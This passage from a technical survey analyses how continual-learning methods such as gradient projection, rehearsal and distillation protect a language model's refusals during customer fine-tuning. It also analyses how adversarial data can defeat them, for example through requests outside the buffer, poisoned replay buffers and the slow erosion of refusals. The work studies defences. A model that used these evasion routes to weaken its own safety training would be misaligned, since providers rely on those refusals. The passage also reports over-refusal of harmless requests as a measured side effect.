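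A-GEM also limits only the average loss across old tasks. It needs less computation than GEM, an earlier method with a separate constraint for each old task, but Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM gives better guarantees about the worst-case forgetting of each task. Under A-GEM, refusals about weapons could weaken while refusals about fraud became firmer, with no change in the average. A provider could treat each category of harm as a separate task and use GEM, which has to solve a small optimization problem whenever an update would break a constraint.

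Orthogonal gradient descent protects the model's outputs instead of its loss. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, compute the gradient of the output on each of a selection of old examples, once, after training on the old task. They convert these gradients into perpendicular directions v_1, …, v_N and remove all of them from every later update:

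g̃ = g − Σ_i (g · v_i / ‖v_i‖²) v_i

Projecting each update to be orthogonal to the gradients of the model's outputs on stored examples keeps those outputs almost constant for small steps near the old parameters. The projection uses output gradients because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes on examples the model already gets right. A-GEM averages loss gradients, so a refusal with a probability of 99% can count ten times as much as one with 99.9%.

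To save memory, the gradient projection method stores gradients for only 200 examples per task, and only for the score of the correct output. After five shuffled-pixel tasks, the network still classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% after plain training and 93.2% after joint training.

Protecting only the correct output's score is risky for refusals, because an output's probability also depends on the other outputs' scores. Suppose the score for refusing stays at 6.9 while the score for answering rises from 0 to 13.8. The probability of refusal falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, although the protected score hasn't moved. The provider could also store gradients for the other outputs, but a language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and even 200 gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model contain 1.6 trillion numbers. *The Ideal Continual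 Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

Gradient projection memory needs much less space. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and the gradient for W is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the next layer. Training on an example therefore changes only how the layer responds to inputs that have a component along x. After the old task, they record each layer's inputs on a sample of old examples, find the main directions among them and store these as the columns of a matrix M. Later updates use

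g̃ = g − gMMᵀ

If an old input lies entirely within the stored directions, multiplying it by the change in W gives zero, so the layer's output doesn't change. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. This holds for steps of any size and for any customer data, as long as the provider freezes the parameters that the projection doesn't cover.

The choice of optimizer can undermine all three methods. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter's update separately, which can turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. Farajtabar and colleagues leave Adam to future work. A provider can avoid the problem by projecting the update after Adam has rescaled it, instead of projecting the gradient.

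### A proof that holds for any later task

Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that the method doesn't forget in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network's output is linear in its parameters:

f(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + ∇f(x; w_0) · (w − w_0)

Every update on a later task is orthogonal to ∇f(x; w_0) for each stored example x, so the dot product of this gradient with the weights never changes. The model's output on x therefore stays the same as it was at the end of x's own task, however many tasks follow.

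This argument makes no assumption about the later data. The tasks don't have to be jointly realizable or arrive in random order, and the customer's data may contradict the refusals. In the linear regime, the guarantee holds for every dataset, which is true of few results about forgetting. But that regime requires the gradients to stay constant throughout training, and the guarantee covers only the stored examples.

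Abbana Bennani and colleagues also bound the error on new examples from the old tasks, and this bound does depend on the later data. For each task it includes a term that grows with the task's dissimilarity from what the model already knows. Without regularisation, the dissimilarity is

S = ỹᵀ κ⁻¹ ỹ

where ỹ is the gap between the answers the task requires and the model's current outputs. The matrix κ contains the dot products between the gradients of the task's examples, after projection. In the earlier linear example, with two inputs 10° apart, S is 0.008 if the second answer agrees with the first and 131 if it is the opposite. The guarantee for requests the provider didn't store is therefore much weaker when the data are hostile.

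They tested the assumption of constant gradients by comparing the original method with a variant, OGD+, that recomputes the stored gradients after each task.

| Benchmark | Parameters per training example | Forgetting with the original method | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled-pixel digits | 2 | 9.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 points | 8.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 28 | 20.9 points | 21.6 points |
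| CUB-200 (birds) | 1,166 | 13.0 points | 12.9 points |

Recomputing the gradients helped in the two small networks, where gradients change more during training. The network with 1,166 parameters per example forgot 13 points with or without recomputing, so outdated gradients can't be the main cause there. The examples the method didn't store are a more likely cause.

OGD+ recomputes the gradients only between tasks, so it would not help a provider during a single fine-tuning job. The provider would also have to recompute them during the job, which requires keeping the safety examples.

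### When the data contradict the refusals

If the customer's gradient lies entirely within the protected directions, projection removes it completely. In the logistic example, where a single parameter controls refusal, A-GEM reduces the hostile gradient to zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the new task, as the provider wants, and still refuses 99.9% of the time. Under elastic weight consolidation at its natural strength, the refusal probability fell to 1.1%.

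A language model has billions of parameters, so some of the gradient from adversarial fine-tuning usually lies outside the protected directions. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step still reduces the new task's loss as long as any of the gradient remains after projection. Their proof, which they intended for useful tasks, also applies to harmful ones.

In an example from the linear model, the provider has stored a request x₁, for which the correct output is +1, meaning refusal. An attacker trains the model to output −1 on a request 10° away. Only 3% of that request's squared length is at right angles to x₁, so orthogonal gradient descent learns about 33 times more slowly than plain training, but it eventually fits the attacker's example. A third request, which the provider hasn't stored, lies 10° further on.

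| Request | Output before the attack | After plain training | After orthogonal gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, x₁ | 1.00 | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| Attacked, 10° from x₁ | 0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Not stored, 20° from x₁ | 0.94 | −1.01 | −2.97 |

Projection protects the stored request perfectly but makes the damage to the third request worse. The weights have to move 11.4 instead of 2.0 to fit the attacker's example, because projection blocks most of the useful direction. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that a solution to both tasks lies close to the old parameters, but contradictory data can make this false. A provider who stops training early would still benefit from the slower learning.

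Gradient projection memory (Saha et al.) has a similar gap, because it stores only enough directions to account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length. Suppose two requests in the safety data are 10° apart. The direction midway between them accounts for 99.2% of their total squared length, so with a threshold of 97% the method would store only that direction. The difference between the two requests stays unprotected, so the exact guarantee fails even for requests in the safety data. An attacker can use this difference to reverse the answer to either request, although this takes about 130 times as many steps as plain training.

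A-GEM removes at most one direction per step. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.16 for entirely harmful data, and at that value, projecting out the safety gradient would remove only 2.6% of the squared length of the update. The rest doesn't raise the average loss on the stored batch to first order, but it may still weaken refusals outside the batch. This fits Alssum and colleagues' finding that the attack success rate for A-GEM was higher once the data included harmful examples.

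Storing more directions would close some of these gaps but leave the model less room to learn honest customers' tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that orthogonal projection confines new tasks to smaller and smaller subspaces and can break down when the tasks' inputs overlap substantially. Maths problems and harmful requests written in the same language probably overlap in many of a model's layers.

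*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) treats gradient projection memory's complete block on movement along stored directions as too restrictive. It assigns each direction an importance and allows some movement along the less important ones. This helps honest customers but gives up the exact guarantee, and a hostile customer can use the same freedom of movement.

### When the training path bends

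Data that don't contradict the refusals can also pull the model towards protected directions. The customer's gradient may be orthogonal to all of these directions at the start of training, but it changes as the weights change.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both at zero after safety training. The safety loss is (λ/2)y², so only y matters for refusals. The customer's loss is

L_user = −x − cxy

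Its slope in the y direction is −cx, which is zero at the start. The first update therefore changes only x and looks harmless. As x grows, the slope in y becomes steeper and training starts to move y too. For gradient descent with very small steps over a short time t,

x ≈ t

y ≈ ct²/2

safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in a paper listed as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, generalise this with what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the customer's loss and F the Fisher information matrix for the protected behaviour at θ_safe. P is the projection onto the d directions in which F is largest. The condition has three parts:

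- Sensitivity is low-rank. Each of the d directions has an eigenvalue of at least λ, and the eigenvalues of all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- The customer's gradient starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so ‖P g(θ_safe)‖ ≤ ε.
- The curvature of the customer's loss turns the path towards them, so ‖F^½ P ∇g(θ_safe) g(θ_safe)‖ ≥ γ, with γ above zero.

The product ∇g g in the third part describes how the gradient changes as the model starts to follow it. In the two-parameter example, γ equals c√λ.

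Under these conditions, the model's movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least about (γ/2)t² early in training, apart from a small term proportional to ε. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. This would explain why safety can look stable for a while and then fall quickly.

In the first version of this work, from February 2026, Turbal and colleagues described the loss of alignment as inevitable under these conditions. In the June abstract, they still say the three properties guarantee degradation and report a proof of its fourth-power onset, but they write more cautiously that static first-order protection "can fail". The February proof does not establish a guarantee because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The two-parameter example avoids this problem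 because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

### Does the fourth-power law apply to projection?

The drift theorem describes ordinary gradient descent without projection. It requires the gradient to be nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions only at the start of training. This fits the case where a provider checks a dataset's initial gradient and then trains on the dataset normally. The clean data that Yi and colleagues measured would pass such a check.

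In the two-parameter example, a provider who removes the y component from every update keeps y at zero, so the safety loss never rises. More generally, if the provider projects every update away from a fixed set of protected directions, the model never moves along them, and the drift in the theorem can't occur. Any damage must come from directions outside the protected set, from higher-order effects, or from a change in which directions are sensitive.

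To see the effect of sensitive directions that turn, replace the safety loss with

(λ/2)(y − kx²)²

The safe parameter settings now form a curved valley instead of a straight one. At the starting point the Fisher matrix is the same as before, so a provider who computes it only there can't tell the two valleys apart. The damage with λ = 8, c = 1 and k = ½ is:

| Training time | Straight valley, plain training | Straight valley, fixed projection | Curved valley, plain training | Curved valley, fixed projection |
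|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0.026 | 0 | Below 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.41 |

In the curved valley, fixed projection causes fourth-power damage because it keeps the model on a straight line while the valley bends away. Plain training does very little damage, but only because this value of k makes the valley follow the path produced by the customer's loss. With most other values of k, both methods would cause fourth-power damage.

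The curved valley also meets all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition, yet under plain training the damage at first grows as the eighth power of time. An appendix to the February version covers the case where the sensitive directions turn, but it adds a requirement that the drift outpace the turning, which this example doesn't meet.

Recomputing the sensitive direction at every step would keep the model in the valley if the steps are small. A-GEM does something similar by calculating g_safe at the current parameters. In the straight valley, A-GEM would let y rise very slightly and then hold it there. Its main weakness is that one average gradient can't represent every refusal.

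Gradient projection memory's exact protection also holds when the training path curves. If an old example's inputs lie entirely within the stored directions at every layer, the model's output on that example can't change, however far or along whatever path the projected updates move the weights. The February version's conclusion that projecting updates into null spaces gives only temporary protection is therefore too broad, though it may still apply to inputs that such a defence covers only approximately.

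It's unclear how quickly the sensitive directions turn in a real language model. Guo and colleagues measure drift as the logarithm of the ratio of curvature after fine-tuning to curvature before it, which captures a change in size but not in direction.

A change in size matters too when the provider has left some sensitive directions unprotected. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) gives an exact formula for the damage when training moves the parameters by δ:

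damage = g_safe · δ + ½‖δ‖² κ̄

Here g_safe is the safety gradient at the start, and κ̄ is a weighted average of the curvature in the direction of δ along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. As in the logistic example, κ̄ can be far higher than the curvature at the start, so a long move in a direction that seemed too flat to store can still raise the safety loss substantially.

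### Experiments on two small models

The February version includes experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Data for fine-tuning | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
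|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
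| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They also calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model by applying the original model's Fisher matrix to the change in weights, which amounts to predicting the damage from the curvature before fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for models trained on the harmful examples and the two kinds of bad advice than for those trained on the ordinary datasets. The score did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from harmless data, although those examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70.

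With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning less reliable. This seriously limits the score's use for a provider that trains only LoRA adapters. Calculating the score also requires the change in weights, so a provider can do it before testing a model but only after training it.

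The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe completions, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was unavoidable. The eigenvalues also fell steeply among those 100, which does support the claim. But the researchers didn't measure γ, which they thought would take too much compute, and they didn't test a projection defence or whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

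### Hostile data

The fourth-power law applies to data whose gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions. Openly harmful data usually pull towards those directions from the first step, which the February version treats as a simpler case. Suppose the customer's loss in the straight valley is −x − 0.16y. Then y grows in proportion to t and the damage grows with t², so doubling the training time only quadruples the damage. But the damage starts sooner, and at t = 0.1 it is about 0.001, ten times as much as in the example where the path bends.

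Projection is well suited to this case because it removes the direct pull at every step. The rest of the hostile update can still do damage through directions the provider didn't store, or through sensitive directions that change during training. Benign data can cause the same damage by accident, but an adaptive adversary can search for data that maximize it. Turbal and colleagues give conditions under which the damage must reach at least a certain size. A provider facing such an adversary instead needs an upper limit on the damage that any dataset within the adversary's budget can do.

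## Checking rehearsal when the stored examples do not cover the attack

Rehearsal keeps stored refusals in the training loss instead of limiting the directions in which the parameters can move, as gradient projection does. When the customer's data weaken a stored refusal, the loss on that example rises, and training to reduce it strengthens the refusal again. How well this works depends on which requests the provider stored and how heavily the loss weights them.

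### What each method adds to the loss

In plain rehearsal, the provider keeps a buffer of harmful requests paired with refusals and minimises

L_user(θ) + λ · (mean over the buffer of −ln p_θ(refusal | request))

Dark Experience Replay, which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, also stores the old model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If f_θ(x) stands for the current logits on request x and z for the stored ones, the loss is

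L_user(θ) + λ · (mean over the buffer of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²)

Learning without Forgetting has no buffer, so its penalty applies to the customer's own examples. Alssum and colleagues compare the last hidden state h, the layer just before the logits:

L_user(θ) + β · (mean over the customer's examples of ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²)

The last two methods use distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs or internal state.

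According to *The Ideal Continual Learner*, plain rehearsal assumes that one parameter setting minimises the expected loss on every task and that the stored examples are independent random draws from the old task. If the parameters are also bounded and the loss doesn't change too abruptly, joint training on the stored and new examples comes close to the best possible result on each task. But for the remaining error to be small, the buffer must hold many more than n ln n examples, where n is the number of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, n ln n is about 180 billion, whereas Alssum and colleagues stored 250 examples.

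Rehearsal often works much better than this theorem guarantees. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that rehearsal nearly eliminates forgetting on ordinary tasks, even when the model generates the old examples itself.

If the tasks share a solution, the weight λ hardly matters in theory, because any positive weights lead to the same set of solutions. If the data contradict each other, there is no shared solution, and the weight determines the outcome. *The Ideal Continual Learner* also describes a stricter learner that considers only the parameter settings that are best for the old task. When the new task contradicts the old one, this learner keeps a solution to the old task, which the paper counts as a failure and calls being "obsessed with the past". A provider protecting refusals would want this behavior, but rehearsal produces a compromise between the two tasks.

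### The same requests with opposite answers

Suppose the buffer holds r refusals and the customer supplies a harmful answers to the same requests. Each refusal counts λ times as much as one of the customer's examples. If the model refuses with probability p, the loss on these examples is

−λr ln p − a ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

p = λr / (λr + a)

With 250 refusals, 500 harmful answers and λ = 1, the model refuses one time in three. Raising the refusal rate to 95% requires λ = 38, and raising it to 99% requires λ = 198.

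Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove the same rule for a model that already knows an old and a new behaviour and learns only how often to use each. After training, the model uses the old behaviour in exactly the share of cases that old examples make up in the training data, which is zero if there are none. They count keeping a share of the old behaviour as preventing forgetting, but if refusals made up a third of the training data, the model would refuse only a third of harmful requests and be of little use to a provider.

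λ has a different effect when the loss averages over each dataset, as in the formulas above. With 5,000 customer examples and 250 stored refusals, a λ of 1 gives each refusal 20 times the weight of a customer example. The refusal probability is then 91%, and a λ of 1.9 raises it to 95%. Averaging also prevents a customer from overriding the buffer just by adding more examples. Even if every customer example contradicts the buffer, the refusal probability p is λ/(1 + λ), so a λ of 19 keeps it at 95%.

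Dark Experience Replay resists contradiction much better. In the logistic example, refusal depends on a single logit θ, which starts at 6.9. If each stored logit counts λ times as much as a customer example, training stops where

a·p = 2λr(6.9 − θ)

For r = 250 and λ = 1, the two methods give:

| Harmful answers to the stored requests | Refusal probability with plain rehearsal | Refusal probability with Dark Experience Replay |
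|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 33% | 99.7% |
| 1,500 | 14% | 98.1% |
| 6,900 | 3.5% | 50% |

The gradient on θ from a harmful answer never exceeds 1. The same limit applies to the gradient from a refusal in plain rehearsal, but the gradient from a stored logit keeps growing as θ moves away from its stored value. Buzzega and colleagues first write their penalty as a difference between probabilities, then switch to logits because they consider the two equivalent under mild assumptions. The two versions differ greatly for confident refusals under attack, because the one with probabilities would give almost the same results as plain rehearsal.

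### Requests that only resemble each other

Plain rehearsal does better in practice than the formula for direct contradiction predicts. Alssum and colleagues tested SafeInstr, a baseline that mixes refusals into the customer's data. With 250 refusals and 500 harmful answers among the maths problems, the attack success rate was 5.8%. The formula would give about 67% if the harmful answers had been to the same stored requests as the refusals and every example had counted equally.

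The refusals, the harmful answers and the test requests came from different datasets, so the model could fit both the refusals and the harmful answers. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request are u + v, where u is a general tendency to refuse harmful requests and v is an adjustment for one kind of request. Training can fit the harmful answers by lowering v for their kind while the buffer keeps u high. The model then still refuses other kinds of harmful requests. The model tested also started out refusing almost all harmful requests, and three passes over the data may not have been enough to minimize the loss.

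A hostile customer can remove this help by choosing harmful requests that the model can't distinguish from the stored ones. The model then has no separate v to adjust, so fitting the harmful answers must weaken the stored refusals, and the formula for direct contradiction applies again. Keeping the buffer secret makes such requests harder to choose, but it doesn't change what happens once they overlap with the stored ones.

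### Requests outside the buffer

An attacker can get around rehearsal with just one kind of request that is unlike anything in the buffer. The rehearsal term is an average over requests the provider already has. If the model still refuses all of those but starts to answer another kind, the term and its gradient stay near zero. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies that near-zero gradient.

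A small random sample of the safety data is likely to miss rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of the examples, a random buffer of 250 misses it with probability 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. A buffer of 5,000 misses it with probability 0.7%, but no sample can include a kind of request that isn't in the safety data.

Rehearsal can protect performance on examples that aren't in the buffer. *Rehearsal revealed* notes that networks memorise their stored examples perfectly and that rehearsal still helps on other examples of the old task. That is reassuring when the later task is ordinary, but this wider benefit depends on generalisation, which the loss doesn't enforce.

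Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, show how this can fail without an attacker. They fine-tuned four language models on about 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping or sharing data, such as retaining research data so that others can reproduce a result. The models then gave similar advice about private user data, and the share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

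Adding general safety examples did not reliably reduce this, even when there were four times as many of them as training examples, but adding examples about privacy reduced it substantially. On three general alignment tests, at most 3.8% of answers were misaligned after the same fine-tuning, so the tests barely detected the problem. The protected behaviour was good advice, not refusal, but a provider using a general buffer and a general test would not have reliably reduced the damage and would have largely missed it.

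The same limit applies to methods that adjust the amount of rehearsal during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a method that increases rehearsal when the loss on the stored examples rises, and acknowledges that the method can react only to forgetting that shows up on those examples.

The stored answers matter as well as the requests. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks, with safety data making up a tenth of the training examples. When the safety data came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, three of the four models became more harmful than with no safety data. Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 31.6% of test requests with BeaverTails, compared with 6.3% without safety data and 0.6% with examples it had generated itself. Fang and colleagues blame public datasets' limited breadth and lack of rigorous verification. *DataRx* (2026) likewise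 found that mixing in random safety examples gave highly inconsistent results across safety datasets.

When a safe model generates the examples, it sometimes complies with the harmful requests it generates. Fang and colleagues used a second model to find these replies and then revised them. Dark Experience Replay has the same weakness if the provider stores logits from a safe model without checking its answers.

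Fang and colleagues also cite a bound on the loss of safety that includes the total variation distance between the replayed requests and the original safety requests. Raising λ doesn't reduce this distance. Leaving out a kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the safety data adds only 0.001 to the distance, even if the model then answers every request of that kind.

A buffer can also leave out examples of behaviour other than refusal. Alssum and colleagues' safety training also covered harmless requests that sound harmful, but their buffer for Dark Experience Replay held only harmful requests and refusals. After training on a mix of 90% maths problems and 10% harmful data, the model using Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests on tests of excessive refusal, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting. They suggest that the extra safety data made the model more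 sensitive to anything that looks harmful.

All of this assumes that the customer can't change the buffer. Alssum and colleagues fill theirs before the customer's data arrive. The original Dark Experience Replay samples continuously from everything the model trains on, so a hostile customer's examples could enter the buffer and be replayed in later jobs. Methods that train a generator to produce the old examples are similarly vulnerable. Kang, Shi and Zhang showed in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* that hostile new data could make such a system forget old tasks while its accuracy on the current task stayed high.

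### When rehearsal increases forgetting

Replaying a stored example can even worsen the damage to other examples. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for overparameterized linear regression without noise, where all tasks share a solution.

Their argument needs only three inputs. The numbers below are an illustration:

- x₁ = (1, 0, 0), an old example with the correct output 0
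- x₂ = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), another old example with the correct output 0
- x₃ = (0, 0, 1), the new example, with the correct output 0.447

The model starts with all its weights at zero, so it gets both old examples right. Training on x₃ alone changes only the third weight. The error on x₁ stays at zero, but the squared error on x₂ rises to 0.089. If the trainer also rehearses x₂, training lowers the first two weights to cancel the third weight's effect on x₂. This removes the error on x₂, but the prediction for x₁ also depends on the first weight, so the squared error on x₁ rises from 0 to 0.128.

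The difference is much larger if x₁ is common and x₂ is rare. Suppose 99 old tasks contain x₁ and only one contains x₂. Average forgetting is then about 0.0009 without rehearsal and 0.128 with it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that, in sequences of this kind, forgetting without rehearsal goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, but rehearsing one badly chosen example prevents this.

They also construct pairs of tasks in which rehearsal increases expected forgetting even when the examples are chosen at random. These constructions use a buffer too small to cover the old task and a particular angle between the tasks, and one needs only three dimensions. Rehearsal can't hurt if the model would forget nothing without it. In their random two-task setting, it also can't hurt on average if the smallest principal angle between the tasks is more than 45°. Storing enough examples eliminates forgetting.

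The effect also occurs in nonlinear models. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from sixes and then ones from sevens. Storing two examples from the first task increased forgetting, and rehearsal helped only with four or more. When the first task was zeros against ones and the second was sixes against sevens, rehearsal always helped.

The language-model results show no sign of this effect. When Alssum and colleagues cut the buffer for Dark Experience Replay from 250 examples to 50, the attack success rate rose from 2.3% to 3.5%, so more rehearsal helped. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that earlier theory has mostly covered linear regression, two tasks or training without rehearsal, so it's hard to say when a large model would be at risk. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that adding a correct refusal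 to the buffer can only help. In the example, the new task also determines where the error goes, and a hostile customer chooses that task.

### Distillation on the customer's own data

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) needs no representative buffer because it uses the new data to represent the old task. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may sample the old task poorly. When they used the method to add bird recognition, a very different task, to a network trained to recognise scenes, accuracy on scenes fell 3.8 points more than in a network whose old weights they had frozen. The corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 for joint training on both datasets.

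Their network had a separate output layer for each task, so the two parts of the loss didn't have to conflict. A language model has only one output layer, so they conflict when the customer supplies a harmful answer. The main loss pushes the model towards that answer, while the distillation term pushes it towards the refusal.

Suppose the distillation term matches output probabilities, as in the original method, and the safe model refuses 99.9% of the time. Leaving aside a temperature setting in the original loss, the lowest point for each harmful example is

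p = 0.999β / (1 + β)

At β = 1, the setting that Li and Hoiem mostly used, the refusal probability falls to 50%. Keeping it at 95% requires a β of about 19, but the same β applies to everything else in the dataset. If the safe model answers a maths problem correctly 20% of the time, training raises that to 60% at β = 1 but only to 24% at β = 19. The provider can't make the term strong enough to block the harmful answers without also blocking most of what an honest customer wants to teach. Rehearsal avoids this conflict because its extra term applies only to the provider's own requests.

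Each harmful example adds its own distillation term, so the number of harmful examples doesn't appear in the formula. The formula therefore can't explain why the method worked in Alssum and colleagues' tests when a tenth of the data was harmful but failed when a fifth was. Their version matched hidden states, and they tested it on requests other than the training examples, so their results also depend on how well the method generalises.

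Generalisation must also explain why the method worked on clean maths problems, where the distillation term was never computed on a refusal. Keeping the model's internal state steady on maths happened to preserve its refusals too. A hostile customer can choose data for which this doesn't happen. The ten harmless-looking examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals contained no harmful requests, so a distillation term computed on them would have had no refusals to preserve.

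## Judging the experiments by how strongly the data were aimed at the defence

An experiment tests a defence only against the data the experimenters chose, and experiments can be roughly ranked by how strongly those data were aimed at the defence. In the weakest tests, the new data are benign and any loss of refusals is accidental. In stronger tests, experimenters mix benign data with a fixed set of harmful examples, chosen without regard to the defence. In the strongest tests, they optimise the data against the model, and sometimes against the defence as well.

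Attackers can always use benign data, so a defence that fails on benign data also fails against them. A defence that withstands benign data may still fail when the data are aimed at it more strongly. For refusals in language models, the main evidence on continual-learning methods comes from Alssum and colleagues, who tested the least targeted and moderately targeted kinds of data. The experiments with the most targeted data used image classifiers.

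### Benign data

Alssum and colleagues used three base models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Base models have no safety training, so all of it came from the team's 10,000 examples. They then trained the models on a customer's task with LoRA, for three passes at a single peak learning rate of 0.00005. The tasks were maths problems (5,000 examples), movie reviews (5,000) and Python code (10,000). Methods that need stored safety examples were given one for every 20 examples in the customer's data.

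They measured safety by averaging the attack success rate over three public sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI), with another language model, Llama Guard 3, as the judge. Besides the better-known methods, they tried Refresh Learning, a form of rehearsal that makes the model unlearn slightly before each update, and MagMax, which merges models after training. For each parameter, MagMax keeps whichever change from the base model is larger, the one after safety training or the one after the customer's task.

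The results for Llama 2 on benign data were:

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: task score | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: task score | Code: attack success | Code: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
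| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Every method reduced the attack success rate on every task, and the three that use stored refusals kept it below 2%. The methods usually did little harm to performance on the customer's task. On maths, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay solved 14 fewer of the 500 test problems than the model trained with plain fine-tuning.

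Elastic weight consolidation let the model learn the maths task but lost many of the refusals, while on code it kept most of the refusals but cut the task score by more than half. This pattern could come from a penalty that is too weak in some directions and too strong in others, or from a penalty strength that suits neither task. Alssum and colleagues don't report the strength they used. Either way, 44.8% on harmless maths problems is already a failure, even without an attacker.

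These rates are hard to compare with those from other studies of benign data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), for instance, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a fixed list of phrases such as "I cannot". That rule would count a garbled reply as a success, which is one reason to also report a judge's harmfulness score, as the paper does.

### Benign data mixed with harmful examples

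Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the customer's data with requests and harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They took forward only the methods that had balanced safety and task performance well on benign data, and added three existing defences for language models: Lisa and SafeInstr, which both use safety data during fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA. On the maths task, the attack success rates were:

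| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeLoRA | Not tested | 24.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeInstr | Not tested | 5.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
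| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

A-GEM was almost as safe as Dark Experience Replay on benign data, so benign tests alone would have shown little difference between them. Once a tenth of the data was harmful, A-GEM was about seven times less safe. It also rose to 15.0% on movie reviews and 6.8% on code.

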